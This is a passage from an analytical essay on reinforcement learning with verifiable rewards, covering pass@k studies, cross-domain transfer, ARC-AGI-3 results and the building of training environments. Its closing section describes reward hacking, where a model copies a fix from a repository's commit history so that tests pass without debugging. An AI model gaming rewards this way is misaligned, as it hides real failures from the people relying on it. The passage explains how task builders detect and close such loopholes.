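| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

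The evidence that training fails to widen the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that training narrows it. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. On the new problems, the trained models' pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six scored slightly higher than the base model.

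A model could also reach a high pass@k by luck, since AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000. The team therefore read the base model's solutions to problems it rarely solved. They found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 school problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge clearly. The programming results followed the same pattern, even though software tests are much harder to pass by guessing.

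They also listed which of the 30 AIME problems each model could solve. The 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a similar list of about 50 programming problems, there was one that only the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining both helps and limits RLVR. A pretrained model makes sensible attempts often enough to earn rewards, but attempts that depart far from what it learned in pretraining are usually nonsense and earn nothing. RLVR also makes the model's attempts more alike. Making the trained model's output more random recovered some of the lost range of problems it could solve, but not all of it.

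Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-weight model that had learned from R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k plotted. So a small model can learn to solve a broader range of problems, at least from a teacher that can already solve them.

### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA challenged this view in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than was usual in academic work, on about 136,000 examples from several domains. On some tasks, the starting model never succeeded, however many attempts they sampled, while the trained model succeeded every time.

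Critics object that the comparison doesn't show where the curves cross. *ProRL* compares the starting model with a final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and an intermediate one that is already far from the starting model. To test Yue's claim, one would take a checkpoint from early in training, find the score at which its curve crosses the starting model's, and see whether further training ever lifts the model above that score. A prominent chart in *ProRL* uses pass@16, which would not show the crossing in the example above. In several plots, the final checkpoint also seems to do worse than the intermediate one at very high k.

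The starting model had also been trained on R1's solutions, so some of the later gains may come from reinforcement learning drawing out what it had already learned from them.

These objections don't explain the tasks that went from no successes to complete success. *ProRL* is good evidence that long training can produce this change on some tasks, but weaker evidence that it can do so in difficult mathematics, where such a change matters most.

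### Skills that researchers build themselves

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary base model learned in pretraining, so a skill that looks new after RLVR may be one the model already had but rarely used. Several teams have avoided this problem by inventing skills and controlling how the model learns them.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to see whether it could learn to apply one function to the result of another. According to a blog summary of the same title (2025), the functions had uninformative names such as func_16, and the prompts no longer included their definitions during reinforcement learning.

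Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach a model to combine them. When they added some problems with two functions, the model improved at longer combinations that it had never trained on. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts did not produce this improvement. With many attempts per problem (high k), the base model caught up on problems with one function, and largely on those with two, but the trained model kept its lead on problems with three or more. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier negative results came from tests on which the base model already did well at high k.

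Other experiments suggest that training has to include combinations of skills. *OMEGA* (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills and trained models on each skill separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills helps less with combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on two-part mathematics problems did better on three-part ones. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

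The new ability can be uneven. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Training helped the model with problems that had more numbers or needed unfamiliar forms of expression. But it learned expressions that split into two balanced halves before long nested ones, and it stayed weak at some of the nested ones.

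In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) watched new procedures form. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c". In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a string to a single letter within 256 tokens. Applying the rules one at a time would take too many tokens on the harder problems, so the model could solve them only by finding shortcuts.

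The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After training, the model could solve problems at that level within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues, who knew all the rules and could check every step, found that the model had begun to merge valid steps. For example, it rewrote "bae" directly as "a" instead of going through "bc". It reused these merged steps on later problems.

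Fine-tuning on successful attempts produced many more invalid shortcuts than GRPO did. It trains the model to copy everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes that happened to do no harm, whereas GRPO also discourages steps that are more common in failed attempts.

The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved the circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. It also correctly used one kind of simplification that training had never required, on seven of nine circuits. However, these problems are hard because of the token limit, and the starting models might have solved more of them step by step if the limit had been higher. The experiments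 therefore show that RLVR can create a shorter procedure, but not that it can teach a model to solve a wholly unfamiliar kind of problem.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw no new strategies emerge. They taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method at random, then trained them on longer problems with reinforcement learning. Models taught one method levelled off at about 50% or 60% accuracy. Those taught both reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited which problem.

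Part of this disagreement is over what counts as a new skill. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that training made the model better at chaining steps, but they count this as improving an existing strategy, while Yuan's team would call a similar change a new skill. Neither group claims that a model learned something unrelated to what it already knew. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a theoretical paper from 2026, likewise attributes reinforcement learning's gains on unfamiliar problems to new combinations of familiar steps.

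### When new skills appeared

In these experiments, new combinations of steps generally appeared when the base model could already carry out each step in some form and the training tasks required it to combine them. At least a few of its attempts at the whole task also had to succeed, and the test tasks had to be ones it could not already solve by trying many times.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested the last two conditions in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

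On problems with up to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points, both on those problems and on harder ones. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of the simplest problems set in a particular kind of story. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve complex problems set in that kind of story when the simple ones made up 1% of the data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less. So a company may not need much pretraining data about a subject before RLVR becomes useful, although this threshold comes from tiny models and may not hold for large ones.

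*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning needs an initial success. Qu taught three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the digits by one place and adding three to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the models, but it raised the third, Gemma, from zero to 48% at pass@1. Before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once.

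Training on a few worked examples also supplied the missing successes. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models that had failed to learn, had a pass rate of 6% after 100 worked examples of mixed problems. Reinforcement learning then raised its pass rate to 45% and its pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so the model became more reliable and could also solve more of the problems. With 300 examples, its pass@64 was already 89% before reinforcement learning, and most of the further gain was in pass@1, which is closer to the pattern Yue's team found.

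Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce one particular sentence. A model that started with a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so after about 40 steps without progress, while a smaller model that started at 0.5% never did. At those rates, a group of eight attempts would include at least one success about 25% and 4% of the time, respectively. They also found that a reward for partial progress, such as how closely the output resembles the target, can teach behavior that the base model almost never produces. They could design such a reward because they already knew the target sentence or, in another test, the solution to one mathematics problem, but most open problems don't come with a reliable measure of partial progress.

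On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, a small amount of teaching can have a similar effect. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Standard RLVR changed their average pass@256 by −0.5 points, consistent with Yue's result. The team then added a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability, did more reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated this for three rounds. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the base models. This shows how developers can get past the limit of plain RLVR, but because the teacher supplied some of the missing reasoning, it doesn't show that RLVR can do so alone.

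### From small models to frontier systems

The models in these studies had at most 32 billion weights, and most had far fewer. The training runs were small too. Yue's 450-step run used about 460,000 attempts (128 prompts per step, eight attempts at each), while R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million, with a much larger model. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could eventually take a model past its base model. They found that raising the number of training attempts per prompt from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k at high k.

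The leading companies don't seem to have published comparisons of their own base and RL-trained models over enough attempts to settle the question. Meta's result for Muse Spark covers only 16 attempts per task, and in Yue's study the base model often overtook the trained one only after many more than that. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score doesn't settle it either, because outsiders don't know how many of the problems its base model would solve in a thousand attempts.

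There are two reasons to expect frontier models to gain more new skills from RLVR than small models do. A larger base model has more component skills to combine, and it will have fewer tasks where its pass rate is too close to zero for training to start. But pretraining probably covers mathematics and programming best, and Zhang's team found that on problems pretraining already covers, reinforcement learning makes models more reliable but doesn't extend the range of problems they can solve.

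The limit may also matter less to companies than to researchers who study RLVR in isolation. A company can train its model on worked solutions to problems the model never solves, or add a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that focuses on the missing skills. In Zhang's experiments, such a stage followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, with the same total compute. A company that does this is still scaling a familiar recipe, but some of the new skills come from the added data.

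### Reliability over many steps

For long tasks, the difference between a new skill and a more reliable one partly disappears. If a task has n steps, all of them must succeed, and mistakes are independent, the chance of completing it is the success rate per step raised to the power n:

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
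| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A base model that succeeds at each step 1% of the time would complete a twenty-step task with probability 10^−40, so no feasible number of attempts would produce a success. A trained model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete the task 12% of the time. On single steps, pass@256 would show little gain from training, since the base model already scores 92%. But for anyone who wants the whole task done, training has added a new capability, because the task was practically impossible before.

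Searching can replace some of this reliability if a verifier can check each step. With up to two attempts at each step, the trained model would get each step right 99% of the time and complete the task 82% of the time, using about 22 attempts in total on average. To match this, the base model would need up to 459 attempts at each step and would use nearly 2,000 in total on average. If the work can't be checked until the end, the base model has no practical way to catch up.

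Compounding may also explain some of the apparently new skills in the controlled studies. Suppose training raises a model's success rate per step from 30% to 95%. On a task with eight steps, the untrained model would have only a 1.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), while the trained model would have a 66% chance of succeeding on its first. This would look like a new skill even though the model had only become more reliable at each step. Compounding can't explain all the results, however, because Qu's models performed both operations almost perfectly and still never combined them. Choosing and linking steps therefore seems to be a skill that a model also has to learn.

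Real tasks differ from this calculation because a model can notice and repair a mistake, or make an early mistake that spoils everything after it. Losing the ability to solve some tasks can also matter more in long projects than in short ones. In the example with the crossing curves, the trained model never solves 40% of the tasks. If one of a project's twenty steps is a task the model never solves, the project fails however reliable the model is at the other nineteen.

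## Do gains in trained domains carry over to untrained ones?

Office work contains far more kinds of task than anyone has built training environments for. Improving models by adding domains therefore depends on transfer, which is improvement on kinds of task not included in training. If transfer is strong, a modest set of well-chosen domains might cover most of the work. Otherwise, developers have to build tasks for every skill they want, and the model stays unreliable at any they overlook.

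### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

Amodei expects strong transfer. In his interview with Patel, he cited OpenAI's first language models as evidence. GPT-1 learned from roughly a billion words of literary text (fan fiction, as he recalls), and getting better at that text did not make it much better at other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a far broader sample, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and began to do tasks it had not been trained on. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, which amounts to a crude linear regression.

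He thinks reinforcement learning is now making the same shift. Companies began with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. In his view, an environment that imitates a spreadsheet program mainly serves to add variety, and enough variety should give the model a general ability to use software. He also claimed that training on checkable tasks already improves performance on uncheckable ones: "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He gave no measurements, and he had some doubt about uncheckable work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

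The analogy is imperfect. GPT-2 was about ten times as large as GPT-1, as well as being trained on broader text. OpenAI could also get that text by scraping the web, whereas there is no comparable stock of ready-made tasks with graders, so companies have to pay for new ones.

Patel raised an objection based on the views of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, though he warned that his paraphrase might not match what Sutton thinks. The objection is that a system that learned as people do would not need separate purpose-built environments to learn Excel, PowerPoint and web browsing. If models do need them, they may lack the core of human learning, and companies are scaling the wrong thing. Patel also asked why anyone would build an environment to teach models to use Slack if, as Amodei believes, they can already learn as they work from the material they are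 given.

Amodei conceded that models need far more data than people do and called this a puzzle, but guessed that it doesn't matter. He thinks training falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning, so a trained model can adapt quickly to what it reads.

Amodei claims that broad training eventually transfers, while the objection is mainly about how much training that takes. Both could be right if a model needs to train in hundreds of environments before it can learn a new program without an environment built for it.

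A good test would train copies of a model with the same compute and the same number of tasks, but spread the tasks over 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 domains. Each copy would then attempt work that shares no subject, tools or answer format with its training. If Amodei is right, the gains on unfamiliar work should climb towards the gains on trained work as the number of domains grows. If the gains on unfamiliar work stay at a few points however many domains are added, developers will need an environment for each program. It would also help to know how many tasks a model needs to learn its hundredth program compared with its tenth. The available experiments each cover part of this test.

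### Six domains, one at a time

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable examples from six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation". In simulation, the model predicts what a piece of code will output, or works out its input, without running it.

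To measure transfer, the researchers took 3,000 examples from each of six domains and trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on each set. They trained one more copy on all 18,000 examples. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added to the base model's scores on 13 tests. The middle column averages the gains of the five copies trained on domains other than the one tested.

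| Domain tested | Trained on this domain | Trained on one other domain (average) | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 10.6 | 19.5 |
| Code | 9.3 | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Science | 3.7 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Logic | 25.4 | 2.5 | 23.7 |
| Simulation | 8.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Tables | 23.2 | 4.3 | 21.7 |

Training on other domains gave the model 62% of the gain in mathematics that training on mathematics would have given, but only 10% of the equivalent gain in logic. A model with 32 billion weights showed much the same pattern. The science row comes from one test of at most 200 questions, where sampling error alone is about three points, so training on science may be no worse for science than the alternatives.

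Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the difference. The base model's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning in almost any domain could draw out those skills. The data covered the other three domains much less, so the model needed direct training on them. This fits the earlier finding that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at skills it learned in pretraining. It also means that transfer is strongest in domains where developers need it least, because the model already has much of the skill.

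Training on other domains helped less on the harder of two coding tests. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the copies trained on other domains gained 4.8 points on average, compared with 11.5 for the copy trained on code. On the more difficult LiveCodeBench, they gained 2.0 points, while the copy trained on code gained 7.8.

Training on harder problems can help within a domain, but here it lowered scores on some tests outside it. When the team trained a model only on harder mathematics problems, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME than a copy trained on the unfiltered set, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a coding test. It also scored 3.0 points lower than the copy on one test about tables and 3.5 points higher on another.

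In the last column of the table, the copy trained on all six domains came within two points of each specialist or beat it, so the domains hardly interfered with one another. This is better news for anyone who plans to add domains, but it only shows that one model can learn several domains at once. It doesn't show that the gains carry over to a domain the model never trained on.

The same distinction matters for Guru's main result. The team trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights on the full collection and tested them on 17 benchmarks. The models beat the best comparable open models by an average of 7.9 and 6.7 points, respectively. More than a quarter of the smaller model's lead comes from the Zebra Puzzle, a logic puzzle that Guru includes in its training data and that the rival models had barely learned to solve.

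Two of the 17 benchmarks fall outside all six domains. One tests whether a model follows instructions, and the other is a mixed collection of questions. The smaller Guru model scored lower than one of the more narrowly trained models on both. The larger Guru model scored highest on both, by 0.2 and 5.5 points.

### How far mathematics transfers

Mathematics has been the most common training subject, so researchers have studied its transfer most closely. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK*, compared mathematics with general questions on subjects such as law, economics and physics. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on each kind alone and on mixtures of the two. I have averaged their results separately for the five general tests, which are mostly exam questions, and the two mathematics tests:

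| Training | General tests | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 44.2 |
| Mathematics only | 51.2 | 74.3 |
| General questions only | 49.2 | 63.6 |
| Two parts general, one part mathematics | 52.8 | 71.3 |

Training on mathematics alone improved the general scores more than training on general questions did. One reason may be that many of the general questions were multiple choice, where a lucky guess earns the same reward as good reasoning. When the team removed the answer options from the questions in another training mixture, the average score rose by 1.2 points.

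The model trained on the best mixture beat the one trained only on mathematics by 1.6 points on the general tests, but by only 0.3 points across all seven tests because it did worse on mathematics. Its clearer advantage was that its correct answers used 28% fewer tokens, since the mathematics-only model wrote long solutions even to simple factual questions.

However, gains from training on mathematics do not always carry over to other domains. In brief training runs that each used a single dataset, the NuminaMath problems raised the model's average general score by 3 points, while a synthetic set called PersonaSkill-Math lowered it by 12. PersonaSkill-Math still improved the model's mathematics at least as much as NuminaMath did on one of the two tests.

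Transfer also depends on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other subjects. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred more than those trained to imitate worked solutions.

To check this, the team trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of a larger model's reasoning. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7 to 53.8 with reinforcement learning and to 49.8 with imitation. On tests that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions, the average rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1 with imitation. The team found that reinforcement learning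 kept the model's output closer to the base model's, which left less opportunity to damage other skills.

On four other reasoning tests, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 30.2 to 51.0. (The paper prints the final average as 60.0, which doesn't match the four scores.) Two thirds of the gain came from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Both imitation-trained copies made a similar jump on that test, so the base model was probably failing to present its answers properly, and I wouldn't count most of that gain as learning to plan. The average gain on the other three tests was 9.5 points, which is still substantial for a model trained only on mathematics.

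The founder of a company that builds training tasks told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other capabilities. The founder has a commercial reason to favor tasks that are harder to build, but experiments with tool use support the claim.

### Specialists and joint training

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares training one model on several domains together with training a specialist model in each domain and then combining the specialists. The study covers mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and "agent" tasks, in which the model calls software tools over several rounds. It starts from a 4-billion-weight model already trained on about 14 million worked examples.

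For one test from each domain, the table shows the starting score, the score of that domain's specialist, the highest score of any specialist from another domain, and the score after joint training.

| Test | Before RL | Own specialist | Best other specialist | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 | 81.2 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
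| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| Instructions (IFBench) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 40.8 | 61.2 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 50.6 | 60.7 |

Mathematics scores again rose after training in almost any other domain, and rose most after training in instruction following. The mathematics specialist even outscored the science specialist on science. But none of the four specialists trained in other domains beat the starting model at tool use by more than 0.6 points, and the mathematics specialist beat it by 0.3.

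According to *To Mix or To Merge*, this is because attempts in the other domains contain no tool calls or back-and-forth, so the model gets no practice at either. Adding the other domains to tool tasks did seem to help a little, since joint training beat the tool specialist by 1.6 points. This resembles a researcher's advice to Barber and Denain that tasks should be similar enough to draw on common skills.

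Joint training also took less compute, about 10,100 GPU-hours compared with about 17,200 for the best method of combining specialists, which trains one model on the guidance of all five. Joint training averaged 61.2 over nine tests, compared with 61.6 for that method. A company that adds domains can therefore train on them in one run without losing much performance, at least with five domains and a small model.

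### Unfamiliar tools and rules

Using office software is closer to tool use than to taking an exam, so experiments in interactive environments are more relevant to the objection about Excel and PowerPoint. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model in one environment and tested it in five: an online shop, a search engine, a household described in text, a grid world, and a crafting game based on Minecraft. The five included the environment it was trained in.

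On average, training a 3-billion-parameter model in one environment raised its score there by 51 points and its scores in the other four by 3. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 41 and 3 points. Training in one environment could also lower the score in another. Training the larger model in the grid world lowered its score in the online shop from 29% to 10%, while training it with the search engine instead raised that score from 29% to 47%.

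Within one environment, the same models' gains carried over very well. Training the larger model only on the easier shopping tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17% to 78%.

New facts don't seem to be a serious obstacle either. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes search agents that trained in one fictional world and then answered questions about others that shared no facts with it. They did about as well in the new worlds as in the original. They could not have memorized the answers for the new worlds, so they must have learned how to search.

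These results suggest that a model can handle harder tasks and new facts as long as the tools and rules stay the same, but struggles when they change. For example, a model trained to use one spreadsheet should be able to work with other people's spreadsheets, but the training may not help it much with a customer database.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which scores in unseen environments fell as training went on, while scores in the trained ones rose. Xi and colleagues found that they could train a model in several environments, one after another or mixed together, with little forgetting. Like the Guru result, this shows that a model can accumulate trained skills, but not that it needs training in fewer of them.

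### What happens as environments multiply

So far, each transfer result comes from training on one domain or a few. Amodei compares this situation to GPT-1, and his argument is about training on many domains. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a 2026 position paper, makes a similar case. It defines an environment as a set of rules that a program can run, and argues that agents will generalize only if developers vary the rules, not just the tasks.

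Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *RLVE*. They wrote 400 small programs that each generate one type of problem and check the answers. The problems include sorting a list, solving a Sudoku and finding an integral. Each program makes its problems harder once the model solves 90% of those at the current hardest level, so the model never runs out of suitably difficult problems.

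They set 50 of the programs aside as a test and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. All four models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion weights, did better on the 50 unseen types of problem as the number of training types grew. A single program can generate endless problems, so training on one type wasn't worse for lack of problems, and the variety itself must have helped.

The researchers then tested whether this carries over to established benchmarks. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's ProRL project that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RLVR. Training it on all 400 programs for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, code and logic by 3.4 points. Continuing to train it on its original data instead raised the average by 0.5 points after 3,600 GPU-hours.

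That comparison changed the difficulty schedule as well as the variety, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that fixed the number of programming problems at 20,000. The model did better in mathematics, which it had not trained on, when the problems covered four types of task than when they were all of one type.

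These findings suggest that Amodei is right that gains carry over, but they leave the size of the effect uncertain. The 50 unseen problem types in Zeng and colleagues' test came from the same designers as the training types, and the model answered all of them in text, without tools. The unseen types therefore differ less from the training types than a shopping environment differs from a grid world. A gain of 3.4 points from 400 hand-built environments is also small if the goal is to cover most office work.

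Adding variety may also stop helping after a point. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026) reviews several systems that automatically generate environments for tool-using models. In one, Agent-World, the average score over four domains roughly doubled as the number of environments rose from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off. Another, Endless Terminals, produced large gains on its own generated tasks but little improvement on a human-written benchmark, unless the model first learned from worked examples.

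Amodei could reply that a thousand automatically generated environments may be nearly as narrow as the fan fiction GPT-1 was trained on, if they all come from the same generator. That is a fair reply, but it makes his prediction harder to test, because any plateau could then be blamed on too little variety. He would need to say in advance how much variety should be enough.

### Transfer to work that no program can check

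Amodei's claim about uncheckable work is harder still to assess, because researchers need scores to measure transfer and usually get them from tests with answer keys. Even the tests that Huan and colleagues label "non-reasoning" have fixed criteria. The instruction-following test is perhaps the closest to everyday use, and the score of the model trained on mathematics rose only from 69.2 to 70.0, which doesn't show that training on mathematics makes a model better at planning or writing.

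In the interview, Patel suggested that Amodei's emphasis on verification showed he didn't believe in generalization, since people get better at things whether or not anyone can grade the results. Amodei answered that he was nearly sure because he could already see the transfer happening. He said he could still be wrong if models master all the checkable work and many of the skills carry over, but not enough to cover the rest. Anthropic may well have internal results that support his confidence, but the public experiments described here can't confirm that he is right.

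### ARC-AGI-3

All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and transfer could be much stronger in frontier systems. The most striking evidence about frontier systems comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. The leading models had already trained extensively on mathematics and code by then, but that training had not prepared them for these games. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the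 model's context. The lower score is the fair comparison with March, and the gap between the two September scores shows how much the harness can affect the result.

Scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, as one would expect if broader training had begun to transfer. The games used for the official scores aren't public, so a model is unlikely to have memorized them. It has to discover each game's rules while playing, which is the kind of learning on the fly that Patel found missing.

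The same rise would also have occurred if developers had trained on similar games. Once the format was known, they could build as many games as they liked, and a program can easily check whether a player has won. The hidden games would then be new tasks in a familiar kind of environment, and even small models transfer well to such tasks. Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect on a smaller scale with an earlier ARC test, which used static puzzles. Logic training that included such puzzles raised their 7-billion-parameter model's score from 2.5% to 8.5%, while training on any other domain added at most one percentage point.

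We can't tell from the score which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. It would help if a company reported how a model performs when its training leaves out all games of this type. Failing that, first-day scores on the next test in an unfamiliar format should be informative, because nobody will have had time to build practice material for it. If the leading models start near zero again, they will have learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 without becoming much better at unfamiliar ones. A first score of 30% or more would be much better evidence for Amodei's view than any score models have achieved on ARC-AGI-3 since its release.

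## What does it take to add another domain with checkable answers?

Gains seem to carry over only weakly to unfamiliar software, so a developer who wants a model to be good with spreadsheets, expense reports and customer databases probably has to train it on each of them. How far a company can get by adding domains therefore depends on how much money and work each one takes.

### Building one task

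In the pivot table task, the model gets a workbook of sales records and has to summarize revenue by region. Most developers don't own a spreadsheet program they can run in thousands of copies (Google is an exception), so they build a clone or buy one. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies that sell training environments, most of them start-ups with fewer than 20 employees.

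The clone has to accept the model's actions, such as a click or a typed formula, and return the new state of the sheet. It also has to start every attempt at the same prompt from the same state, because the training step compares those attempts.

Next, someone who knows the work writes the tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe contractors from each profession who design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the scoring. Here the prompt might be "Show last year's revenue by region, excluding returns", and the expected solution would be a finished table.

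The grader takes more thought. If it compares the file with the expected solution cell by cell, it will fail a correct table that lists the regions in a different order. If it checks only the totals, it will pass a model that calculated them elsewhere and typed them in, leaving the user with a table that can't be refreshed when the data change. The builder has to decide which results count as success and write checks that distinguish them from failures.

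Then a model attempts the task dozens of times, and the builder reads the results. Repeated failures may mean that the task is hard, but they may also mean that the clone has a bug, the reference table is wrong, or "excluding returns" has two reasonable interpretations. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many people have an AI model throw together a copy of a website that is too buggy to train on. First versions of bought environments may also contain bugs or reward the wrong behavior, and sellers hire experts to stress-test them, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article on the trade in training data.

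### Succeeding for the wrong reason

Successful attempts need checking too, because of reward hacking. In the standard example, a builder makes a task out of a real software bug by taking the project's code from just before the fix and asking the model to make the failing tests pass. But a code repository also stores its history as a series of saved changes, called commits. If the builder copies the whole repository, the copy includes the later commit that contains the fix. A model that looks through the history can copy the fix without understanding the bug.

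The tests pass, so the grader gives the full reward. Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed, one by finding the bug and one by copying the fix from the history. Both get an advantage of +1.73, so training reinforces searching the history as much as debugging. Over many such tasks, the model could learn to look for the answer first, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Builders can delete the later commits, and cut off internet access if the fix is also online. But they usually find such loopholes one at a time. A founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a task against hacking. The 18 people they consulted in early 2026 consistently ranked resistance to hacking as the most important quality of a good task, even though models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year.

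### How hard the task should be

A model also has to solve a task occasionally before it can learn from it. The builders' rule of thumb, at least one success in 64 or 128 trial attempts, is a cheap test for this. The chance that a task passes the test is its pass@64 or pass@128:

| True pass rate | At least one success in 64 | At least one success in 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27% | 47% |
| 1% | 47% | 72% |
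| 2% | 73% | 92% |
| 3% | 86% | 98% |
| 5% | 96% | 99.9% |

At a pass rate of 1%, 64 attempts include at least one success only 47% of the time, so a builder who applies the rule strictly will discard more than half of the sound tasks with that pass rate. Doubling the number of attempts saves many of them but doubles the cost of the trial. The rule works much better for tasks with pass rates of 3% or above, which fits the interviewees' minimum of 2–3%.

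Some buyers also want harder tasks. One person suggested a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the tasks at 0% become learnable after some training. But an impossible task also has a pass rate of 0%. Builders can check that a task is solvable by asking a second expert to solve it without seeing the solution, but this roughly doubles the expert work on the tasks that take longest.

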